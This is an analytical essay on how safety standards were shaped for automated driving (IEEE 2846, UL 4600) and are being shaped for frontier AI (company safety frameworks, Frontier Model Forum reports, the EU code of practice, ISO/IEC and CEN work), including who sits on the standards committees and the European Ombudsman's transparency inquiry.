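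Two later documents extended the approach but did not restore the original plan. IEEE 3321-2024, a recommended practice, gives guidance on how to choose values for the assumptions, update them as a situation develops and check whether they suit the developer's safety targets. It comes closer to supplying the missing numbers, but it gives only methods for finding them and leaves the developer to choose the targets. The 2025 amendment, IEEE 2846a, adds lane changes and more types of road user. According to slides by IEEE (2023), the planned amendment would not prescribe how an automated car should behave in the new situations.

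### Dilution or honest narrowing

This history can easily be read as industry weakening a standard. Intel announced a model and a test, competitors joined the group, and the published standard requires neither the model nor the test. Companies can keep their existing planning software and choose their own values. The group's officers in 2020 worked for Intel, Waymo and Uber, which all had a stake in keeping that freedom.

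But Intel had never promised the missing values. In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already said that regulators should set them. Weast repeated the point in IEEE SA's *Driving Responsible Advancement of Automated Vehicles*, an interview about the finished text, and compared the values to speed limits, which governments set according to how much risk is acceptable. An engineering association has no obvious authority to make that choice for the public.

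The research did not provide obvious figures either. IEEE's working group reviewed 30 technical documents and found top pedestrian speeds ranging from 1.8 metres per second for walkers in a laboratory to 12.4 for people running across a junction, which is about the top speed of the world's fastest sprinters. A car designed for the higher speed would have to crawl past every parked van in case someone ran out, and designing only for walking speed would risk hitting running children.

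This explains the missing values but not the missing model and test, which were most likely left out because of rivalry between firms. Nvidia is unlikely to have welcomed a standard based on a model that Mobileye accused it of copying, and other developers had their own designs to protect. The available status reports do not record who asked for the change, so this is an inference. If it is right, the committee kept a single firm from controlling the standard by settling on what all the firms could accept, which protected Mobileye's competitors but did little for other road users.

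The standard may still be useful. It gives regulators a list of values to set, and it makes developers' assumptions easier to compare if the developers disclose them. IEEE's publicity claimed more. The 2022 overview said that only IEEE 2846 provides a framework for acceptable risk, and Weast said that consumers could trust safety to be consistent across brands and regions. The standard doesn't support either claim while each company can choose its own values. The overview identified only two regulations that contained such assumptions, the German one and a United Nations rule on automated lane-keeping.

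### UL 4600 and its prompts

UL, by contrast, did not try to define safe driving. In April 2018, a month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, Mike Wagner spoke about automated vehicles at a UL event. Wagner ran Edge Case Research, which specialised in the safety of autonomous systems. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the talk led to a standards project with Wagner's colleague Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University as lead technical contributor. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) published the standard's first edition on 1 April 2020.

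UL 4600 lists what a developer's safety case must address. Its first edition was 281 pages long, most of them lists of hazards, conditions and engineering pitfalls, including lightning strikes and black tyre tread on fresh black asphalt. Each clause states a requirement, followed by "prompt elements", the specific points to consider. UL grades these points as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Koopman called the result a list of "Did you think of that?" questions. Developers may set aside points that do not apply to their vehicle, but must add hazards that the lists omit.

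One prompt concerns perception. A developer who claims that a car perceives its surroundings acceptably well must support the claim by measuring at least how often the system misses a real object and how often it reports one that isn't there, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which used the voting draft. UL sets no maximum for either rate. A car that missed one pedestrian in a thousand and a car that missed one in a million could both satisfy the prompt if each developer could argue that the rate was acceptable.

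Developers can exclude a difficult condition from the car's operational design domain, but they must justify the exclusion. The third edition, by UL (2023), gives the example of a car that is not meant to drive in snow. Snow may still fall unexpectedly during a trip, so the developer must argue that the car can stop safely in its lane. Stopping there creates a new risk, so the developer also needs evidence that snow is rare enough in that area to make the risk acceptable. The checklist is useful here because a company that had only written "no snow" might never have considered the danger of a car stopped in a live lane.

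### Who decides what is acceptable

When Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600, it said the standard sets no pass or fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that whoever writes the safety case decides what counts as safe. The standard highly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards, so that a developer cannot call each one small and ignore the total. How much risk society should accept is outside its scope.

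So none of the three standards sets the number. ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600 leave it to the developer. IEEE 2846 was supposed to leave it to regulators, but developers have to choose it until regulators do.

According to Underwriters Laboratories' official catalogue entry for the first edition, UL 4600 gives criteria for assessing a safety case but does not define a process. It requires a few specific items, such as a log of hazards, but no particular design method. It is still closer to a process standard than to an outcome standard, because a developer meets it with arguments and records rather than by achieving a set crash rate. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case.

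UL 4600 also does not cover road tests of prototypes to the extent that their safety depends on a human supervisor. The Uber car in the Tempe crash, which preceded the project, was a prototype with a safety driver at the wheel. A company that followed UL 4600 closely would get no guidance from it on keeping such a driver attentive. ISO/TS 5083 leaves out the protection of other road users during development, so neither document fully covers the stage at which the best-known early death occurred.

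An independent assessor must examine the safety case, but the assessor may work for the developer. Under the first edition, the assessor mainly checked whether the case was complete and traceable, according to Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2 (2022)* (2022) explains that the second edition also requires the assessor to judge the technical substance. This is an improvement, because a complete and well-organised argument can still be wrong. The second edition still allowed an in-house assessor, who had to keep an arm's-length relationship with the development team. The third edition, in 2023, extended the standard to automated lorries.

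Companies helped to shape this text too. Uber published a safety-case framework in July 2019, and its head of safety, Nat Beuse, said Uber had a lot to contribute because it had already done much of the work. The safety consultants also had a commercial interest. When Fratrik and Nneji (2020) of Edge Case Research presented UL 4600 to mining-safety specialists, they said developers need products to collect the evidence for a safety case. But outsiders can check whether UL 4600 favours particular companies more easily than they can with ISO's documents, because UL lets anyone who registers read the standard online for free.

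### What a claim to use UL 4600 proves

Gatik, which runs automated delivery trucks for retailers such as Walmart, says it uses UL 4600 as the foundation of its safety-case framework. UL Standards & Engagement, which now publishes the standard, cites this as a successful use in an article that also promotes UL 4600 as a way to meet a proposed federal requirement for safety cases. The statement is good evidence that Gatik finds the standard helpful, but it does not show that the company meets every requirement, that an assessor has confirmed this, or that its trucks crash less often than others.

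Lists of supporters show even less, because supporting a standard, or helping to write it, doesn't commit a company to anything. In 2020 Fratrik and Nneji named nine automotive companies under "industry support", including Argo AI, Aurora, Baidu, Intel, Nissan and Uber's self-driving unit. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) was more reserved, calling UL 4600 a "suggested standard" and noting that it prescribes no overall design process or safety method.

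Outsiders have few ways to check a company's claim that it conforms to UL 4600. The standard provides no special certificate, and a company does not have to publish its safety case or even announce that it conforms. When the assessor signs off, Koopman said, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room." A customer or insurer could require the assessment report as a condition of a contract. The report would show how far the company had met the standard's requirements, but it would not include the safety case, so the customer or insurer would still not know what level of risk the company had accepted.

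## Which texts frontier AI standards are being built from

The automated-driving standards are already written, and the task is to trace where their wording came from. For frontier AI, the developers' safety policies, the industry's joint reports and the EU's code of practice are free to read, but there are hardly any formal standards for frontier models to compare them with. ISO, IEC and CEN have published AI standards, but those developed from general rules for managing organisations.

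### What the companies promise

In a frontier safety framework, a company promises to add certain safeguards if tests show that a model has a named dangerous capability. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to write one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published frameworks as of December 2025, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. None of these companies is Chinese, whereas the Chinese company Baidu co-wrote the 2019 paper on automated driving.

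All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for models in use and some form of accountability. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight name conditions under which the company would halt development. Only seven commit the company to testing that tries to bring out everything a model can do. Such testing matters because testers who prompt a model badly or give it no tools may wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

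The thresholds are mostly stated in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's "CBRN-3" threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares against a baseline without generative AI.

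Whether a model crosses a risk threshold can depend on the baseline. Suppose novices succeed at a laboratory task 10 per cent of the time with the tools of 2021, 25 per cent with AI models already on the market and 30 per cent with a new model. The new model adds 20 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only five over the models already on the market. A company that always used the models on the market as its baseline could release one model after another, each slightly more helpful than the last to someone planning a poisoning, and never cross its own threshold.

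A capability threshold resembles an outcome standard because the company measures the model itself. But crossing the threshold requires the company to add safeguards rather than counting as a failure, and the company also judges whether those safeguards are good enough. The frameworks therefore mostly describe a process that begins when a model reaches a measured threshold. New laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold developers to account, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

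### The industry's joint reports

The nearest equivalent to the eleven car companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. All six have their own frontier AI frameworks. The Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* aims to refine the concept of such frameworks and establish best practices for them.

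The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists five technical reports. The first four came out between April and August 2025 and cover capability assessments, risk categories and thresholds, safeguards, and third-party assessments. The fifth, on cyber risks, came out in February 2026. Together they cover most of what a framework contains, much as the 2019 paper covered most of what a carmaker had to think about. They are non-binding guidance for developers.

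The Forum also takes its members' joint views to public bodies. In September 2025 it commented on an outline for a testing standard from NIST, the US government's standards institute. Its letter, *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), cited its member firms' expertise and the consensus they had developed through its technical work. A position that six competitors already agree on is convenient for whoever writes the draft. A small developer or consumer group that disagrees has to produce an alternative by itself.

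### The EU's code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, was drafted through a process unlike that of any of the three car documents. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to chair working groups and write the text. About a thousand participants, including developers, academics and civil-society groups, could comment on successive drafts. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which gave them better access than most participants, but they did not write the text.

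The code's Safety and Security chapter is for providers of models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. A company that signs it agrees to write a framework, identify and analyse risks, decide whether they are acceptable, add safeguards and report to the AI Office. It must also assign responsibility inside the company and report serious incidents. Every signatory has to assess four named dangers (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model) and follow a procedure to identify others.

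The chapter sets no maximum risk. Like UL 4600, it requires the developer to choose a limit and justify it. It leaves practical questions open, such as which outsiders are qualified to test a model. The AI Office held a workshop on that question and published the results as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

### The formal AI standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. An organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign roles, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify that it meets these requirements. The certificate covers the management system, so a developer could in principle obtain one while selling a model that helps novices make a pathogen, provided it had assessed and handled that risk by its own criteria.

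ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk, most of it drawn from ISO 31000, a general risk standard for organisations of any kind. According to the OECD, the AI standard mirrors the clauses of ISO 31000 and adds advice on AI where needed.

EN 18286 is more specific, because CEN and CENELEC wrote it to match the AI Act's article on quality management. That article requires written procedures for design, testing, data, risk management, monitoring after sale, incident reporting and record-keeping. The duties apply to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They involve a frontier model only when someone builds it into such a system, and that system's provider then needs the procedures.

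| Text | Main content | Process or outcome | Written for frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Thresholds, tests and safeguards | Process, with a measured trigger | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum reports | Advice on the same subjects | Process | Yes |
| EU code, Safety and Security chapter | Commitments on assessing and reducing systemic risk | Process, with a measured trigger | Yes |
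| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system for AI | Process | No |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on managing AI risk | Process | No |
| EN 18286 | Quality management for the AI Act | Process | No |

### How far the two traditions fit together

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared the company texts with the formal ones. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative led the work. Some of the 23 authors came from standards organisations, and none listed a frontier developer as an affiliation.

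The paper compares the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which were among the longest established, with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, a guide for writers of safety standards (ISO/IEC Guide 51) and the risk standard for medical devices (ISO 14971). It does not focus on ISO/IEC 42001 because risk management is only one component of that standard. The comparison follows the stages of risk management in order, from assigning responsibility to reducing the risk, and records what each tradition has that the other lacks. It is a close reading of published documents with no scoring, and the paper acknowledges that companies may do more internally than they disclose.

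The two traditions share an outline in which an organization makes senior people responsible, compares the results of an analysis with criteria chosen beforehand, acts on the comparison and revises the system over time.

They differ most over what to measure. Risk standards combine how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. In aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, catastrophic failures must occur less than once per billion flight hours. A threshold about "significantly helping" a novice has no such figure. It leaves out how many novices would try, how many would succeed and how many people they would hurt. Ziosi and colleagues also could not tell whether a company's tiers are comparable across dangers. For example, Anthropic's fourth level for weapons may not represent the same amount of risk as its fourth level for automated AI research.

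A risk standard gives an organisation a procedure for finding risks but no list of them, while most frameworks start with a list and give little detail on how the company would notice a danger that isn't on it. The EU code calls for both a list and a procedure.

In some respects the companies are ahead, because their frameworks cover things that general risk standards rarely do. Several use a quick early test to decide whether a model needs a deeper one, and some provide for incident reporting and testing by outsiders. Ziosi and colleagues also found safeguards in the frameworks that ISO/IEC 23894 barely touches, such as filters against misuse and releasing a model in stages. The standards are stronger on adequate funding and staffing, the limits of the available knowledge, and the risk that remains after safeguards are in place.

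The authors recommend that future standards keep the thresholds but tie them to severity and likelihood, and give reasons for each choice. They also recommend that companies state in advance what actions an assessment can lead to, including stopping development, and define when to involve outside experts. Companies should also give staff protected channels for reporting breaches and assess the remaining risk before release.

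The link between thresholds and likelihood is disputed. GovAI, a research organisation, commented on NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models (AI 800-1). It argued that a decision to release a model should not depend on comparing an estimated risk with a limit for probability and severity, and that the guidance should allow for capability thresholds. The disagreement is about whether anyone can estimate the probabilities. Aviation has decades of flights and component failures to count, but nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted attacks, so a numerical estimate might be little better than a guess. But if a company never has to explain what risk its threshold represents, it can set the threshold to suit its next model. Ziosi and colleagues would accept a qualitative threshold if the company explained why it chose one, so their position is closer to GovAI's than it first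 appears.

Safety cases show the risk of borrowing a term without the practice behind it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their frameworks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that work on safety cases for frontier AI concentrates on the moment of release, when the developer argues that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. In aerospace, they write, a system is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash."

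Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published template in which evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. They work in safety engineering and naturally prefer its methods. Still, a frontier AI standard that simply required "a safety case" would leave developers free to omit that argument. ISO/TS 5083 at least ties its safety case to a given driving feature and environment.

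### What exists for frontier models

The clearest example of a formal project on frontier AI is INCITS 594-202x, *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announced it in June. ANSI is the national standards body of the United States, and INCITS is a committee it accredits to write information-technology standards. The "202x" is a placeholder for the publication year. The project is meant to cover all of risk management for the most advanced general-purpose systems, with advanced cyber and biological threats as examples of the risks.

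SC 42, the international AI subcommittee, does not appear to have a project devoted to frontier models, but it has some on generative AI, the broader class of systems that produce text, images or other content. In October 2024, ISO/IEC opened a new-project ballot on TS 25568, which would give guidance on the risks of generative AI. Singapore has proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI with benchmarks and with "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. SC 42 considered it at a meeting in April 2026, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). A developer could apply both documents to a frontier model, but they also cover much weaker systems.

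ISO/IEC 26200 would have come closer, since it concerns large language models. But the proposal that ISO/IEC put to a vote excludes proprietary models, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Voting closed on 9 December 2025, and by 27 January 2026 ISO/IEC listed the project as a preliminary work item, the stage before a formal proposal. The proposal may have received too few votes, or too few countries may have offered experts.

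In Europe, the Commission does not appear to have asked CEN and CENELEC for any standard on general-purpose models.

NIST contributes guidance and "zero drafts", which it writes with input from outsiders and then submits to a standards body as proposals. The testing standard on which the Frontier Model Forum commented is a zero draft, and it covers AI in general. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft released for comment on 24 November, is more specific to frontier models. "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using a model. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new official name for AI, as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) explained. Agreed methods for measuring uplift would make companies' thresholds easier to compare, even if each company still set its own.

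It is uncertain how much more NIST will produce. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in early November that the responsible centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, but the uplift draft came out about two weeks later.

| Project | Subject | Latest known stage | Specific to frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITS 594-202x | Managing risks unique to frontier AI | Open to contributors since June 2026 | Yes |
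| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | Guidance on risks of generative AI | New-project ballot opened October 2024 | No |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Testing generative AI | Under consideration, April 2026 | No |
| ISO/IEC 26200 | Evaluating and governing large language models | Preliminary work item, January 2026 | No, and leaves out proprietary models |
| NIST draft on uplift | Measuring how much a model helps its users | Public comment, November 2026 | Largely, but it is guidance |
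| European request for general-purpose models | None known | None known | – |

### From a company's threshold to the code

The capability threshold is the easiest element to trace across these texts. It appeared in company policies from 2023. The Frontier Model Forum published a brief on thresholds in February 2025 and a technical report on risk categories and thresholds that June. A month later, the EU code included it as Measure 4.1. For each systemic risk it identifies, a signatory must define measurable "risk tiers" in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached.

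The wording suggests the drafters took the idea from the frameworks. If they had followed ISO/IEC 23894, they would have used consequences and likelihood, but Measure 4.1 requires a definition based on capability and makes risk estimates optional. This doesn't prove the idea came from the companies, because METR and independent researchers had also promoted it. Ziosi and colleagues say that proposals of this kind build indirectly on both frameworks and standards, often without making the relation explicit.

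The code is stricter than the frameworks in two ways. It requires measurable tiers, whereas Microsoft's framework defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible. It also requires a tier that the model has not reached, which is sensible because otherwise a model could pass a company's highest threshold and no further improvement would trigger anything.

But the code doesn't set the level. Anthropic's threshold describes a particular kind of help to a particular kind of person. Measure 4.1 requires a company to write such a description but lets it choose the content, so a cautious company and a reckless one could both comply on paper with very different tiers. IEEE did much the same when it turned Mobileye's formula into a list of assumptions without values. California's Senate Bill 53 is looser still. It requires large developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds, which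 "may include multiple-tiered thresholds".

No formal draft standard is known to include the threshold. INCITS 594 is the obvious place for it, but ANSI's announcement describes only the project's subject, not its provisions.

The code's drafters appear to have taken the trigger from the developers, but the way they divide responsibility for risk from older industries. The developers' frameworks assign responsibility to particular people or groups, depending on the company's structure. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides some questions with the chief executive, while OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee with an oversight role. Under Measure 8.1 of the code, companies should instead cover four functions: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This is closer to the formal standards, which separate the people who manage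 a risk from those who check on them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) also relates the measure to practice in other safety-critical industries. It focuses on Measure 8.1 because that measure most needs clarification, and it includes a checklist for companies.

### Is this the path the car documents took?

Frontier AI standards have developed partly in this order: individual companies wrote policies, a group of them agreed on common texts, and a formal project then began on the same subject. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, endorsed INCITS 594 in ANSI's announcement. He was also due to moderate a session on it at ANSI's summit in July 2026, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. INCITS's AI committee represents the United States in SC 42, so an American text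 would have a ready route to the international level.

The evidence that INCITS 594 draws directly on the Forum's reports is weaker than the evidence for the similar link in cars, which both the companies' own records and the matching headings supported. ANSI doesn't name the drafters of INCITS 594, and Meserole's support could mean anything from authorship to polite approval. Comparing the draft's headings with those of the Forum's reports would probably settle the question.

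The larger difference is that the developers have other routes open. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that the three companies want their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. It would reportedly be modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf, and would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, October 2026) described a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading developers as a path towards self-regulation. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute offered to work with companies on best practice that could later inform formal standards. If the companies' own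 body writes the detailed rules first, INCITS or SC 42 may receive a text that the largest developers already use and have little wish to change.

Europe is the most likely exception. The AI Act lets companies rely on the code only until a harmonised standard replaces it, so a European committee would have good reason to start from the code instead of the Forum's reports. The committee would then be working from a text that public appointees wrote but that contains the developers' central idea. Outsiders might not learn for some time how much of the text or the idea survived, because JTC 21's drafts are confidential until a public enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more openness in that work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU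 standards for AI*, 2026).

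## Who sits on the committees and who votes

Comparing texts can show that a committee dropped a requirement, but it rarely shows who wanted it dropped. Membership lists and voting rules narrow the possibilities by showing who could have insisted on a change. Critics of AI standards rely heavily on these lists and rules when they allege capture.

### A test for capture

Companies sit on almost every technical committee, so their presence is weak evidence that a committee has been captured. Suppose nine in ten captured committees have an industry majority, and eight in ten honest ones do too. If someone thinks a committee is equally likely to be captured or honest, learning that industry holds most of the seats should raise their probability of capture only from 50 to 53 per cent.

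A stronger case needs evidence that would be unusual in an honest committee. For example, the committee might refuse a consumer group's request for a limit without a good technical reason, or the text might favour the firms that wrote it in a way that engineering doesn't explain. The exemption for existing systems in ISO/TS 5083 is weak evidence because it helps all established developers and has a practical justification.

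### The car committees

In the working group for IEEE 2846, the standard on driving assumptions, about 30 organisations had one vote each. Intel chaired the group first and Waymo later, but Intel had only about 3 per cent of the votes, which helps explain how the group could move away from the formula of Intel's subsidiary Mobileye. Giving each organisation one vote stops a large company from outvoting a small one, but it doesn't bring in cyclists and pedestrians, who have the most to lose if a developer assumes too little about how they move.

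UL 4600, the safety-case standard, had nearly 40 voting members, including consumer and government representatives. This more mixed panel also set no acceptable level of risk, so industry's share of the seats may not be why IEEE 2846 contains no numerical limits. A consumer member may have proposed a risk level for UL 4600 and lost, which would be real evidence of capture, but we can't tell that from a list of voters.

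An engineer who wants to work on ISO's road-vehicle committee, Technical Committee 22, starts in the "mirror committee" of a national standards body such as Britain's BSI. The mirror committee follows the international work and decides how the country votes. ISO lists the member countries and officers of Technical Committee 22, but not the experts and their employers.

Outsiders therefore know about individual experts mostly from the experts themselves, as with David Ward's account of the British delegation on ISO/TS 5083. The published records don't show how many of the eleven companies behind the 2019 paper had employees in the ISO group, or how many delegations those employees belonged to.

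### Counting the experts in JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of participants in JTC 21, their AI committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, therefore compiled its own for *Bias baked in* (2025). The group searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and added people whom other members' posts or conference biographies described as taking part. This produced a list of 143 names.

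| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else (by subtraction) | 29 | 20% |

The group's headline figure of 55 per cent includes both consultants and company employees. Consultants do not have to disclose their clients, and some of the group's sources said that large corporations pay them to speak in countries where the corporation has no office. That may be true of some of the 24, but we can't tell from the count how many.

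The 143 people are also neither a full list nor a random sample. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, and all 143 were members, the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39 to 68 per cent, depending on who the other 57 were. A LinkedIn search may well find too many consultants, because they can win clients by advertising committee work, while civil servants gain little from it. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, saw no reason to think that some kinds of member report themselves more readily than others.

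A later survey, sent out by JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness in March 2025, suggests that industry is in the minority. The European Commission later wrote that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Two months before the survey, though, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still supplied the majority. The figures may be compatible if self-employed consultants, otherwise counted as industry, described themselves as independent in the survey. Company employees alone make up only 38 per cent of the Observatory's sample. The survey results are on an internal platform that requires a login, and the Commission did not give a response rate.

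More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, most of which had one person each. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each, Amazon two and Google at least one. The Observatory names nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic, which is unsurprising because the committee works mainly on "high-risk" uses of AI. A committee on frontier models would probably have fewer makers of medical devices and more people from a handful of AI developers.

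People from outside the large companies hold some influential posts. Small Business Standards (SBS) convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. SBS also represents businesses, but small ones rather than the large companies critics worry about. An academic at the University of Bath convenes the group on data and bias. In slides for a talk, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport appealed for more experts and invited anyone with suggestions or papers to get in touch by email. That group, at least, seems to have had trouble finding enough people to do the work.

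### From experts to votes

Experts draft the standards, but countries vote on them through their national standards bodies. EU law gives four organisations, representing small firms, consumers, workers and the environment, a right to take part in European standards work. These "Annex III organisations", named after the part of the regulation that defines them, receive EU money but have no vote. To affect a ballot, they have to persuade the national bodies, whose mirror committees also include many companies.

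Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French AI committee and civil society 4 per cent. In Britain, two of 89 members came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 came from industry. These figures are better evidence than the LinkedIn count because the national bodies published the membership lists themselves.

Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. A head of delegation must present the position agreed by the national committee. Ireland has less than 1 per cent of the population of CEN's member countries, so its vote carries little weight in the population-weighted part of the count. Microsoft also hosted a JTC 21 plenary at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. Hosting a meeting earns goodwill and time with delegates but doesn't change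 anyone's vote.

A multinational gains more from its many branches at an earlier stage, in the working groups. Experts there speak for themselves, and the convenor judges whether they agree. One long-standing participant told the Observatory anonymously about people from seven countries who raised their hands and made much the same point, and who all turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, formerly of the European consumer organisation BEUC, described a similar case on the record. A convenor who sees only names and countries could easily mistake one company's opinion for wide agreement. IEEE's rule of one vote per organisation removes this problem from its ballots.

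Less is known about SC 42, the international AI committee. The Observatory identified some of its officers in early 2025. The chair was a vice president of Huawei's research arm, and the convenors of working groups included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA and a consultant who had spent 17 years at Microsoft. The Observatory had no breakdown of the committee's membership and relied on a 2004 study of ISO standards, which predates SC 42 by more than a decade. In that study, industry and consultants made up half of the participants and non-governmental organisations 3 per cent. The Observatory's sources said that large technology companies are almost alone in the committee, but no published count confirms this.

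### The dispute over quality management

The best-documented attempt to steer a European AI standard involves ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. An expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told the Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt it as the quality-management standard for the AI Act. According to the Observatory, a Microsoft employee had edited the standard in SC 42 and was JTC 21's editor for the corresponding project.

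The objection was about the meaning of "risk". In ISO/IEC 42001 it means risk to the organisation, and in the AI Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For a company that sells software for screening job applicants, unfair rejections matter under the organisational definition as far as they might lead to lawsuits or bad publicity, and the company can weigh them against expected profit, whereas under the Act the harm to the applicants counts in its own right.

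JTC 21 decided against the companies and agreed to start a new project, going through the international text line by line and keeping what fitted. The Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 itself and ruled it unsuitable. The dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year, and some people the Observatory interviewed suspected that large companies wanted the delay. But a company that sells in many countries has an ordinary reason to want one management system for all of them, and would have argued the same way even if it didn't want a delay.

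A public-interest objection prevailed over the text that industry preferred. The Commission supported the objection, and it can deny a standard legal effect by refusing to list it. No public authority had comparable power over ISO/TS 5083, IEEE 2846 or UL 4600.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It asked the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts, make consultants disclose their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It based these requests on the rules the Commission applies to its own expert groups. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September.

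The European Commission answered in February 2026 that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Even the standards bodies' internal platform displays only the national body that appointed each person. The Commission also argued that the public's right to read the law does not cover minutes and drafts, because a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal lists it. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards through their members.

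The Commission rejected the expert-group rules because they require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone employed by a company that provides AI systems. This is a fair objection to adopting all of the rules, but a much weaker objection to publishing employers' names, since an expert can disclose a conflict of interest and stay on the committee.

CEN and CENELEC replied in an annex that, under their rules, working documents should stay within the bodies doing the work, and that anyone can comment on a finished draft through a national body during the public enquiry. They added that they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

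Their code of conduct is somewhat less strict than the Observatory made it sound. The Observatory quoted a commitment not to reveal other participants' identity or affiliation, but the full sentence applies to people using information that is not in the official minutes, and participants can consent to being named. Much like the rule at many private seminars, it lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. The difference is small for an outsider, because the minutes are confidential too. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) had cited the same code as evidence of transparency, noting that participants are reminded of it at the start of every meeting.

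The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied. In a letter of 30 April 2026, published under *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked for a meeting about what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness. She noted that the EU's Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards but had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

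Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures and made several suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later under a headline that mentioned the request for transparency but left out the finding of no maladministration.

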